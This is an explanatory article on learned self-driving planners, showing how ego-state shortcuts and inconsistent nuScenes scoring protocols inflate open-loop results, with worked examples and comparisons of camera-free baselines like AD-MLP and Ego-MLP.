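# Ego-state shortcuts and the open-loop evaluation of learned driving planners

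## Learned driving planners and two ways to test them

A self-driving car's planner outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Researchers call this car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other traffic. The path is usually a series of waypoints, which are positions on the ground relative to the car's current position, each assigned a future time. A common format is six waypoints at half-second intervals, covering three seconds. A separate controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking, and the planner produces a new set long before the car reaches the last waypoint.

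The planner's input varies more. It may include camera images, laser scans, a map, or a list of nearby road users that other software has already detected. It often includes readings of the car's own motion. A planner without a detailed map also needs a coarse driving command, such as left, straight or right, which stands in for the navigation system.

Engineers long built planners by hand. They wrote down a cost for every undesirable feature of a path and had the computer search for the cheapest one. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, point to the weakness of this approach: a cost function that yields human-like driving is hard to write, and in practice takes a great deal of tuning. Imitation learning avoids the problem by starting from recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the training software feeds the network what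 the sensors registered and compares its waypoints with the places where the human's car went next. One such planner, VAD, uses the penalty

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert V_t - \hat{V}_t \rVert_1$$

where $V_t$ is the human's position at future step $t$, $\hat{V}_t$ is the planned position, $T$ is the number of steps, and the double bars add up the forward and sideways gaps. Training adjusts the network until the penalty is small across the whole collection of drives. Nothing in the formula records why the human slowed down or turned.

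The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and error to increase a reward, but this requires a simulator. Imitation still dominated the training of camera-to-path systems in late 2025, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025).

### Inside an end-to-end planner

An end-to-end planner is a network that learns the whole mapping from sensor data to planned path. Two influential examples are UniAD, from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, and VAD, from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*. Both take images from cameras that together cover the full circle around the car and convert them into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a top-down grid in which each cell holds learned numbers describing a patch of ground. Some modules use this grid to detect other road users, and others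 use it to map lanes and road boundaries. A further stage forecasts where the road users will go, and planning comes last. UniAD combines the driving command with a learned vector that represents the ego vehicle and includes information from the forecasting stage. It then uses the result and the BEV grid to predict waypoints, and an optimiser moves these away from ground that other road users will probably occupy. VAD does not use UniAD's dense occupancy maps. It represents lanes and forecasts as lines, and it handles safety during training, with extra penalties for plans that pass too close to a road user or a road boundary or that point away from the direction of the lane.

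These designs assume that perception and prediction improve the plan. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of UniAD. With only the planning task, it had an average error of 1.13 metres from the human's path and a collision rate of 0.77%; with every task switched on, these fell to 1.00 metres and 0.43%. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point for the field. But the numbers came from comparing plans with recorded drives. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), an earlier review, noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a test where its own driving affected what happened next. Jiang and colleagues did run VAD in a simulator as well. So a good part of the case for elaborate perception depended on what the recorded-drive test measures.

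### The ego state, and why a planner would want it

The ego state is the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration, heading and turning rate, sometimes together with its path over the last second or two. Many papers call it "ego status". The car measures these quantities with its own instruments, so they're available even if every camera fails.

A planner has good reason to use ego-state readings such as speed. In three seconds, a car holding 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 45 metres, while one holding 3 metres per second travels 9 metres. The two cars need different waypoints even if the road looks the same, and a plan that ignores the current speed may require harder braking than any tyre can deliver. A single camera image doesn't contain the speed, so a network without the reading has to infer it from the change between successive images. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) criticised the field's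 reliance on the ego state in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, but they granted that combining it with perception ought to be a sensible design.

The ego state can enter an end-to-end planner at two places. The first is the planning module, which can take the ego state as a direct input. The second, which is easier to overlook, is the BEV stage, where many networks use the ego vehicle's motion to align grids from several moments before combining their features.

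Jiang and colleagues made the ego state an optional input to VAD's planning module and left it out of their main results "to avoid shortcut learning". Adding it reduced the average error from 0.72 metres to 0.37. However, Li and colleagues list the released model behind the 0.72 figure as still receiving the ego state at the BEV stage. A planner that a results table describes as working without ego state may therefore have received some of it.

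### Replaying a drive and continuing one

Open-loop evaluation compares a planner's output with a recorded human drive without executing the output. Closed-loop evaluation gives the planner control of the car, nearly always in a simulator, so its actions determine what situations it faces next.

In a simple example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches a queue at a red light, with the last car in the queue 45 metres ahead. The human driver brakes gently, slowing by 1.25 metres per second every second, and stops eight seconds later with 5 metres to spare. A deliberately crude planner is then given the same scene. It has no cameras, and it predicts the car's motion from its present speed by assuming that the present rate of braking will continue until the car stops.

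In the open-loop test, the planner makes its first prediction just before the human brakes. It receives a speed of 10 metres per second and no braking, so it places the car 30 metres ahead after three seconds. The human covered 24.4 metres, so the last waypoint is off by 5.6 metres. The test software records the error, discards the plan, and puts the car back on the human's path at the human's speed for the next prediction, half a second later. By then the human is braking, so the planner receives a speed of 9.4 metres per second and falling, and predicts exactly the stop that the human made. It is also right at every later step of the approach, even though its input contains neither the queue nor the light.

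In the closed-loop test, the same planner starts from the same point, but the simulator moves the car along the planned path. The planner reads a speed of 10 metres per second and no braking, so it plans to continue at that speed. Half a second later the readings are the same, so it makes the same plan. After four and a half seconds the car hits the back of the queue, still travelling at 10 metres per second.

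This example is simpler than a real drive, and its planner is cruder than any serious one, but it isolates the difference between the tests. In the open-loop test, the human keeps correcting the car's position and speed, and the planner receives each correction as new input. In the closed-loop test, a mistake carries over into the car's later position and speed. It can also grow, because a small error takes the car into a situation slightly unlike those in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. This is called distribution shift. The planner was trained on situations produced by human driving but has to handle those produced by its own.

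Closed-loop testing has its own difficulty, because the simulator's designer has to decide how other road users behave. Karnchanachari and colleagues offer two settings. In the first, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, which soon becomes unrealistic. For example, if the ego vehicle stops earlier than the human driver did, a car replaying its log may hit it from behind. In the second, other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from whatever is in front, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording because their behaviour is harder to model.

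Li and colleagues defend open-loop testing more broadly on the grounds that simulated traffic and camera images don't match real ones, whereas a recorded drive supplies both at little cost. Warnings about the limits of open-loop testing predate UniAD. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes it as the easiest way to test an imitation-trained model but adds that good open-loop results need not lead to good driving.

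The gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores may depend on the drives used for testing. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports both kinds of test for five end-to-end planners on more varied scenes, and UniAD and VAD did well in both. It concludes that open-loop scores keep some value when the scenes are complex enough, but that closed-loop testing is still essential. Five planners on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is a reason not to dismiss every open-loop test because of the faults of one.

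Most of the dispute involves nuScenes, nuPlan and CARLA. nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 real driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has images from six cameras, with human-checked labels twice a second. It became the standard open-loop test for end-to-end planners. nuPlan, the benchmark of Karnchanachari and colleagues, has 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, plus software that can run the drives open-loop or closed-loop. CARLA simulates towns and traffic and renders camera images, so an end-to-end planner can drive in it closed-loop.

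### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A shortcut is an input pattern that predicts the right answer on the test data without the reasoning the task is supposed to require. For example, a learner driver who brakes only when the car in front shows its brake lights will seem competent at red lights until she is the first to reach one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, stress that a test on data similar to the training data can't distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that has learned the intended rule, because both score well.

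Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

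A planner has good reason to use its ego state, since a car's present speed limits where it can be in three seconds. But a reading of "already braking" also reflects a decision the human driver made a moment earlier, perhaps on seeing the queue, and a network trained on recordings can use it in the same way as the dashboard light. A planner's sensitivity to its ego state therefore doesn't show whether it is accounting for the car's physical limits or copying the driver's earlier decision. Papers often assume causal confusion without ruling out other explanations. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, for example, attributes the drop from open-loop to closed-loop performance to causal confusion, though distribution shift could produce a drop even in a planner that had identified the right causes.

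### The question raised in 2023

In May 2023, Zhai, Feng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu questioned the nuScenes test itself in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. They trained a small network on 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and the driving command. The network used no camera or laser-scanner data, yet its planned paths scored about as well as those of elaborate camera-based systems. They called it an "impractical toy" and didn't propose that anyone drive with it.

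The toy network may score well without seeing the road because the data are easy. If most recorded drives are uneventful, a car's present motion is enough to predict them. The metrics might also be lenient, so that poor plans score well. Or the camera-based planners might be causally confused and get their own scores largely by relying on the ego state. Any of these explanations could hold without the others, and the toy network's result alone isn't enough to tell which do, so it remains unclear what a good score means.

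## How nuScenes scores a planned path

*TAD-E2E* (Liu, 2025) points out that nuScenes was designed for perception tasks such as detecting other road users. The field never settled on one program for scoring plans. Research groups wrote their own scoring code or borrowed another group's, and the versions differ enough to change results, but they share an outline. At each half-second sample of a recording, the planner outputs six waypoints covering the next three seconds. The code then measures the L2 error, which is how far the waypoints lie from the human driver's path, and the collision rate, which is how often they make the car overlap another road user.

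### Two ways to average the distance

For a single waypoint, the L2 error is the straight-line distance between the planned position and the human's position at the same moment. Averaging over all test samples gives six errors, $e_1$ to $e_6$, one for each half-second step. Papers usually print three figures, labelled 1 s, 2 s and 3 s, along with their mean. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, set out two rules for getting from the six errors to the three figures. UniAD's code takes the error at the labelled moment, $k$ seconds ahead:

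$$L_k = e_{2k}$$

The code of ST-P3, a camera-based end-to-end planner from 2022, takes the mean of every error up to that moment, and VAD's code does the same:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{2k} e_i$$

Recent papers call these the UniAD protocol and the ST-P3 protocol. Suppose the human brakes at 1 m/s² while the plan holds the original speed. After $t$ seconds the plan is $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$ metres too far ahead:

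| Time (s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error (m) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 2.0 | 3.125 | 4.5 |

Under the UniAD protocol, the three figures are 0.5, 2.0 and 4.5 m, with a mean of 2.33 m. Under the ST-P3 protocol, the same plan scores 0.31, 0.94 and 1.90 m, with a mean of about 1.05 m, less than half the UniAD mean.

The ST-P3 protocol also gives more weight to the early part of the plan. The waypoints at 0.5 and 1 second enter all three averages, while those at 2.5 and 3 seconds enter only the last. As a result, the first second of the plan carries 61% of the weight in the final mean and the third second carries 11%. A car can't change its speed or direction much within a second, so its present motion predicts the heavily weighted waypoints best. A planner that merely extrapolates that motion is therefore penalized less under the ST-P3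 protocol.

Under both protocols, a 2 m error counts the same in any direction. On an empty road, a plan that runs 2 m behind the human is harmless, but one 2 m to the left may be in the oncoming lane. Both protocols also treat the human's path as the only correct path, even where another driver might reasonably have gone sooner or waited.

### One planner, two sets of figures

Like *ActiveAD*, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports this difference between the official programs, and it gives scores for the same planners under both protocols. The collision rates also differ, because each protocol treats time the same way for collisions as for distances.

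| Planner | L2, UniAD protocol (m) | L2, ST-P3 protocol (m) | Collisions, UniAD protocol (%) | Collisions, ST-P3 protocol (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 2.11 | 1.51 | 0.71 |
| UniAD | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| VAD-Base | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Under either protocol, UniAD's error is slightly smaller than VAD's. Their usual figures, 1.03 m for UniAD and 0.72 m for VAD, come from different protocols, so comparing them directly makes VAD's error look 30% lower.

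The comparison table of Zhai and colleagues mixes the protocols in this way. They scored their toy network, AD-MLP, with ST-P3's code and copied the rows for other planners from the VAD paper, where UniAD's row follows the UniAD protocol. The table therefore compares an L2 error of 0.29 m for AD-MLP with 1.03 m for UniAD, whose error under the ST-P3 protocol is 0.69 m. AD-MLP still has a clear lead after this correction. The mistake doesn't affect its lead over VAD, which has an error of 0.37 m, because both figures follow the ST-P3 protocol.

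The mistake has a larger effect on the collision column, where UniAD's 0.31% and AD-MLP's 0.19% make AD-MLP look safer, even though it uses no cameras. Under the ST-P3 protocol, UniAD's rate is 0.12%, which is lower than AD-MLP's.

### What the code counts as a collision

To find collisions, the code marks which squares of a top-down grid the recorded road users cover at each moment. It then places a box the size of the ego vehicle at each waypoint. If the box overlaps a square marked for that moment, the waypoint counts as a collision.

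The measured collision rate depends on the size of the squares. Zhai and colleagues ran the human drives in the validation set (the part of nuScenes reserved for testing) through the test. The human drivers hit nobody, but the code marked 2.0% of the drives as collisions with squares 0.5 m wide and 3.0% with squares 0.6 m wide. A car that passes close to a parked vehicle can be counted as hitting it because the squares are too coarse to show the gap between them. In one such case, squares 0.1 m wide gave the correct result, and Li and colleagues adopted that size for their own scoring.

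A false-alarm rate of 2.0% is high for a test in which most of the leading planners score below 1%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the false-alarm rate counts whole drives and the planners' scores are often averaged over time steps. But the gaps between planners are even smaller than the scores themselves. Zhai and colleagues calculated that AD-MLP's 0.19% and VAD's 0.14% differ by only two or three samples out of 4,819.

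The box also points the wrong way in turns. Most planners output positions without headings, so the code keeps the box at its starting angle for all three seconds. By the end of a tight turn, the box may lie nearly sideways across the lane, which can cause both false collisions and missed ones. Li and colleagues reduce this error by estimating the heading from the direction of the planned path.

The protocols also differ in which collisions they count. Lu and colleagues report that ST-P3 and VAD mark both vehicles and pedestrians on the grid, whereas UniAD marks only vehicles. A plan that runs over a pedestrian therefore scores no collision under the UniAD protocol. UniAD's 0.12% may understate its collisions for the same reason, if the rescoring kept UniAD's grid.

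There are also three ways of combining the time steps. The UniAD protocol checks for an overlap at the labelled moment only. The ST-P3 protocol takes the share of steps with an overlap, up to that moment:

$$CR(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i, \qquad N = \frac{t}{0.5}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the box overlaps something at step $i$ and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues object that this treats the steps as independent events, when a car that has crashed at two seconds has crashed. Their version counts the whole plan as a collision if any $I_i$ is 1. The difference is easy to see in a plan that clips another car at 2.5 seconds and is clear of it by 3 seconds:

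| Rule | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD: overlap at that moment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ST-P3 and VAD: share of steps so far | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Li and colleagues: any overlap so far | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |

The last fault is that other road users never react to the planned path, and changing the formula cannot fix this. As in nuPlan's replay setting, if the plan has the ego vehicle slow down earlier than the human driver did, a recorded car may drive into it, and the code counts this as a collision.

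These differences can change which planner looks safer. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods and ran them on the output of UniAD's perception modules. Under UniAD's collision test, the textbook planner with the lowest L2 error collided more often than UniAD's own planner (0.75% against 0.28%). Under Li and colleagues' test, it collided less often (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the textbook planner's collisions under UniAD's test came from two scenes in which the ego vehicle was standing still and the coarse test misplaced its box, and these errors were enough to decide the ranking between the two planners.

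### Leaving the road

A plan can score well on both metrics and still leave the road, because driving over a curb isn't a collision with a road user and may add only a metre or two to the L2 error. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the curb collision rate (CCR), the share of planned paths that cross a road boundary. They draw the boundaries on a grid of 0.1 m squares and test the path against them much as they test it against other cars.

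Their clearest use of it concerns UniAD's final step, the collision-avoiding optimiser. Li and colleagues scored the released model with and without this step:

| UniAD | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | CCR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without post-processing | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| With post-processing | 0.77 | 0.51 | 7.83 |

The optimiser has no information about where the road ends. In one scene that Li and colleagues illustrate, it moves the path away from possible danger in the opposite lane and into the road boundary. The optimiser lowers the collision rate but more than quadruples the share of paths that cross a boundary. Li and colleagues leave it out of their main results, so their UniAD figures there describe a slightly different planner from the one in UniAD's own paper.

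CCR has weaknesses too. Cars can drive over some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes, and the human drivers occasionally did. A planner that barely moves the car also scores well, because the car rarely reaches a boundary. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, the planner produced almost stationary paths and its CCR fell from 2.47% to 1.23%, although its average L2 error rose from 0.37 to 6.16 m.

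Averaging can hide bad paths as well. Li and colleagues took a version of VAD without ego-state input and replaced its camera images with blanks. Its L2 error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 m, but its CCR barely changed, from 3.82% to 3.81%. Without images, the planner produced cautious, nearly straight paths. Because 87% of the samples are straight driving, a fall in CCR from 3.05% to 1.69% on those samples offset a rise from 9.13% to 17.6% in turns. (The column headings in their table are the wrong way round, but their text and the overall averages fit this reading.)

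### The command and the missing futures

Researchers using nuScenes derive the driving command from the car's recorded future path, so the planner receives a coarse summary of the path it is supposed to predict. Under the usual rule, as Zhai and colleagues describe it, the command is "turn left" or "turn right" if the human-driven car moves more than 2 m to that side within the next three seconds, and "go straight" otherwise.

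A navigation system could supply the direction of a coming turn, but not the moment the driver will begin it. If a driver is waiting at a red light to turn right, the command stays "go straight" as long as the car won't be 2 m to the right within three seconds. It changes to "turn right" around the time the car sets off, so even a planner that can't see the light gets a hint that the wait is over.

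The size of this advantage is uncertain. Adding the command to AD-MLP's inputs lowered its average L2 error from 0.35 to 0.29 m, but a navigation instruction given without knowledge of the future would have helped too, so that knowledge probably accounts for only part of the gain. In NAVSIM, a later offline test, the command depends on whether a point 20 m ahead on the route's centerline lies more than 2 m to one side (Dauner, 2024). Because the rule uses a fixed distance instead of a fixed time, the command doesn't reveal when the driver will reach that point.

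Samples from the last three seconds of a clip also lack a complete human path to compare with, because the recording ends too soon. Some groups drop these samples, and others score whatever part of the path exists. Li and colleagues drop them, which leaves 5,119 of the 6,019 validation samples. The 900 missing samples equal six for each of the 150 validation scenes. Zhai and colleagues use 4,819 samples, 300 fewer than Li and colleagues, or two fewer per scene. They don't explain the number, but it would fit ST-P3's practice of skipping the first few samples of each clip because they lack enough history.

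ST-P3's code wrongly filled in missing positions at the end of clips with samples from other scenes, so some of the positions used to train and test the planner were wrong. Li and colleagues didn't rerun a corrected version, because ST-P3's different choice of samples would still have prevented a fair comparison. An unknown part of ST-P3's large L2 error therefore comes from faulty data, so ST-P3 is a poor baseline for measuring progress.

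### The protocols in recent papers

Liu observed in 2025 that leading end-to-end methods often still train and test on nuScenes despite its simple scenes and uniform driving. Papers from 2026 continue to report L2 error and collision rate on nuScenes, but they don't share a protocol. *AutoMoT* (2026) and *FactorDrive* (2026) follow ST-P3's protocol, while *DriveWLA* (2026) follows UniAD's. *PrismAD* (2026) uses VAD's protocol for L2 error and that of SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, for collision rate.

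Other papers report results under both protocols, so readers can compare models under the same one. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports an average L2 error for a single model of 0.44 m under the ST-P3 protocol and 0.77 m under UniAD's. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang et al., 2026) lists the two protocols in separate columns.

The old mistake of mixing protocols also persists. In July 2026, more than two years after *ActiveAD* had explained the difference, *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) listed ST-P3 at 2.11 m, measured under the ST-P3 protocol, beside UniAD at 1.03 m and VAD at 1.22 m, both measured under UniAD's. The same table lists *CLEAR*'s own planner at 0.49 m without stating the protocol. If that figure is an average over time steps, it should be compared with 0.69 m for UniAD.

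Some authors are now more careful about the ego state. *VLGA* (2026) reports both protocols but concentrates on planners without ego-state input, on the grounds that extrapolating the car's motion is enough for a low L2 error. *DriveWLA* points out that its planner receives the ego state and that the UniAD planner listed beside it doesn't. Many of these papers also report other tests. *VLGA*, *AutoMoT* and *CLEAR* include closed-loop driving in CARLA, *PrismAD* uses the closed-loop safety test NeuroNCAP, and *FactorDrive* uses NAVSIM.

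## Planners that see only the car's own motion

AD-MLP, the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues, is a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network. Twelve of its 21 input numbers describe the car's past path, three give its velocity (forwards, sideways and in rotation) and three give the matching accelerations. The last three encode the driving command, with a 1 for the current command and a 0 for each of the others. The velocities and accelerations come from the car's internal data network, whose recordings nuScenes supplies as an add-on to the sensor data.

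If $x$ is the list of inputs, the whole planner is

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad y = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ hold the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layers $h_1$ and $h_2$ have 512 numbers each. The output $y$ has 18 numbers, which give a position and a heading for each of six waypoints. The network has about 283,000 weights in total. ResNet-50, a common network for the image-processing stage of a camera-based planner, has about 25 million.

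Zhai and colleagues trained AD-MLP for six passes through the data on a single graphics card, using the same kind of penalty as VAD.

### What each input adds

Zhai and colleagues trained the network four times, adding one kind of input each time. They later revised the paper, and the two versions give different results:

| Inputs | Average L2 error, first version (m) | Average L2 error, revised version (m) |
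| --- | --- | --- |
| Past path only | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| + acceleration | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| + velocity | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| + driving command | 0.23 | 0.29 |

VAD-Base, the larger of VAD's two models, has an error of 0.37 m when it receives the ego state. In the first version of the paper, AD-MLP had a lower error using only the past path. In the revised version, its error with the past path alone is much higher than VAD-Base's, and it becomes lower only once the velocity reading is added. AD-MLP's collision rate also changed, from 0.12% in the first version, below VAD-Base's 0.14%, to 0.19% in the revised one, though either gap amounts to a few samples at most.

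It may seem odd that acceleration and velocity help so much, since a network could work out both from the past positions. But the calculation is fragile. With positions $p_0$, $p_{-1}$ and $p_{-2}$ taken half a second apart, the acceleration is roughly

$$a \approx \frac{p_0 - 2p_{-1} + p_{-2}}{(0.5\ \mathrm{s})^2}$$

An error of 5 cm in $p_0$ changes this acceleration estimate by 0.2 m/s², which moves the predicted position after three seconds by 0.9 m. The estimate is also half a second out of date. A direct reading avoids both problems, which is probably part of the reason for the drop from 0.97 to 0.49 m.

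### The label-leak objection

Li and colleagues objected to AD-MLP's use of the past path. A human driver, not the planner under test, produced that path, so using it as input might leak the label by giving away part of the answer. They also thought the comparison was unfair because, by their account, no existing planner used the past path.

In December 2023 they answered the objection by testing Ego-MLP, a network that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle (its heading) and driving command. Its average L2 error was 0.35 m and its collision rate was 0.37%. Under the same scoring code, VAD-Base with ego state in its planner had an error of 0.37 m and a collision rate of 0.33%. The collision rates differ most at three seconds, where they are 0.85% for Ego-MLP and 0.67% for VAD, a gap of about nine plans out of 5,119.

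So a camera-free network can be competitive without the past path. Including the path lowers the error by about 6 cm, based on AD-MLP's revised figure of 0.29 m, but this estimate is rough because the two groups scored different sets of samples.

The two papers disagree about whether the comparison was unfair. Zhai and colleagues list the past path among VAD's inputs and say they chose their own inputs to follow VAD's. Li and colleagues are probably more reliable on the released VAD model, since they ran it and thank two of its developers for help and the model weights. But their claim about existing planners was too broad. *GPT-Driver* (2023), published two months before their paper, describes a planner made from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, whose prompt includes the last two seconds of the car's path.

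The objection also applies to the car's current speed and acceleration, which result from the human driver's actions just as much as the past path does. Ego-MLP keeps both as inputs, along with a driving command derived from the future path. Removing the past path made the comparison fairer, but the remaining inputs still depend on the human driver.

### Why extrapolation works for three seconds

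Ego-MLP at least learns from human drives. Li and colleagues also scored a rule that learns nothing, which is to continue straight ahead at the current speed. The table sets it beside Ego-MLP and the camera-based planners, with and without ego state. (The UniAD rows leave out its collision-avoiding optimiser.)

| Planner | Where the ego state enters | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | CCR (%) |
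| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight at current speed | The rule itself | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | Sole input, with the command | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | BEV stage and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD-Base | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base | BEV stage and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

Without ego state, both camera-based planners have a larger L2 error than the rule, and VAD collides as often as the rule does. The rule has the advantage of receiving an exact speed, which the camera-based planners have to infer from images. But the rule can't turn, brake or avoid anything, and a demanding test of planning should penalize that more heavily.

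Planners that see only the car's own motion score well in open-loop evaluation mainly because most of the recorded driving is close to steady motion. Li and colleagues class 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) puts the share at about 75% and warns that it can hide a model's weaknesses. In the validation set, 87% of the samples carry the "go straight" command. That share is probably higher because the command rule also counts a car waiting at a junction or creeping round a bend as going straight.

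Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern in the training set, where nearly 70% of future headings lie within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the current one. That 70% probably includes some real bends, since a car that turns steadily through 0.2 radians over 30 m ends up about 3 m to one side, enough to leave its lane. However, a network that knows the car's turning rate can continue a bend once the driver has started it.

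The short horizon helps as well. A planner that knows the car's speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ can predict the distance covered as

$$s(t) = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

and this goes wrong only if the driver changes the acceleration within the three seconds. Suppose that a driver is travelling at a steady speed and starts to brake at 1 m/s² one second after the planner makes its prediction. The prediction is exact for the first second. It is then 0.5 m too far ahead at two seconds and 2 m at three. Under the ST-P3 protocol, the average error comes to only 0.26 m, less than the average for any planner in the table. At eight seconds the gap would be 24.5 m if the driver were still braking. Three seconds is long enough for a car to reach a hazard but often too short for the driver's response to it to show up in the score.

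Liu reports that his group also got good nuScenes scores with an MLP that took vehicle state as input. He calls this result unreasonable and takes it as a sign of a problem with the data. This problem was part of the argument for building a new dataset.

### Where the match breaks

The camera-based planners are better at staying on the road. Ego-MLP matches UniAD's collision rate and beats its L2 error, but it crosses a road boundary almost twice as often (a CCR of 2.93% against 1.59%). The straight-ahead rule does far worse, at 8.62%. Within three seconds, 15.7% of its paths cross a boundary, which is close to the 13% of samples that carry a turn command and suggests that the rule fails mainly in turns. Ego-MLP's input includes the direction of the turn but not the position of the kerb.

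The advantage is much clearer for UniAD than for VAD. UniAD has a lower CCR than Ego-MLP even without any ego state, so it must be getting useful information about the road from its cameras. VAD's rate of 2.47% is only a little below Ego-MLP's. Without ego state it rises to 3.82%, which is worse than Ego-MLP, even though VAD detects lanes and road boundaries as one of its tasks. (There is also a small inconsistency in the published table. Ego-MLP's rates at one, two and three seconds average 3.13%, not the printed 2.93%, but the ranking is the same with either figure.)

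So Ego-MLP's parity with the camera-based planners is specific to L2 error and collision rate.

### What the two papers claimed

Zhai and colleagues wrote that a planner that knows only the car's own state can't drive in the real world, a prediction that other groups later checked in CARLA. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the nuScenes metrics may not reflect which planners are better. But much of their evidence, such as the concentration of headings around straight ahead, concerns the recorded drives, which a better metric wouldn't change.

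Li and colleagues treated the data and the metrics as separate problems. They answered the question in their title, whether ego status is all you need, with "yes and no". Ego status is enough to match the leading scores in this test, but they held that a safety-critical system shouldn't rely on it alone. They also thought the reliability of open-loop results on nuScenes would remain in doubt even if planners weren't given the ego state.

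Li and colleagues went further than Zhai and colleagues by conjecturing that recent camera-based planners score well because they rely too much on the ego state and the scenes are easy. The motion-only results can't establish this, because a camera-based planner may use its images well on drives where images add little. To test what a planner relies on, Li and colleagues had to change its inputs.

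### Ego-only baselines in newer papers

Training an ego-only network takes little effort, and listing its score lets a reader see how much of a new planner's result the car's motion could explain. Early papers on language-model planners didn't always list that score. *GPT-Driver* leaves it out of its results table, although the paper appeared five months after AD-MLP. Its planner scored 0.44 m under the ST-P3 protocol, and 0.84 m under UniAD's protocol against UniAD's 1.03 m. The paper takes these results as a sign that a fine-tuned language model imitates drivers better than MLP-based planners, but AD-MLP, a plain MLP, scored a better 0.29 m under the ST-P3 protocol.

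The missing baseline matters even more in the paper's experiment with only 1% of the training scenes, where GPT-Driver's error was 1.89 m and UniAD's was 5.37 m. The paper attributes the difference to the language model's ability to generalise. But GPT-Driver's prompt explicitly includes the car's motion, and a model may need only a few examples to learn to extrapolate it. Training an ego-only network on the same 1% would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

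Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *AutoMoT* includes Ego-MLP's 0.35 m and 0.37% in its nuScenes table, which also has a column showing how each planner receives the ego state. Other papers control the input. *From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) tests its planner with and without ego state, and *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) leaves the ego state out, citing Li and colleagues.

Planners without ego state still tend to have a larger L2 error than Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras. The larger model in *VLGA* averages 0.50 m under the ST-P3 protocol, the lowest error among the planners without ego state listed in the paper. *GridDriver* (2026) reports 0.47 m for a planner whose language model receives no explicit ego-state input. It notes that the planner's BEV features may still carry ego state, so the score may not reflect vision alone. Planners without ego state have a harder task than Ego-MLP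 because they must judge the car's speed from images, so their larger errors don't show that they are worse planners.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 58 nuScenes results but omits AD-MLP and Ego-MLP. It does include BEV-Planner, a camera-based planner from the same paper as Ego-MLP. Of the 37 planners with language components for which the survey gives an average L2 error, 17 have a lower error than Ego-MLP (0.35 m) and only seven have a lower error than AD-MLP (0.29 m). These counts are a rough guide, since the planners differ in their inputs and the papers may differ in their scoring code. Without the two baselines, a reader of the table can see that an error of 0.33 m is less than half of UniAD's 0.69 m, but not that a network without cameras gets about the same result.

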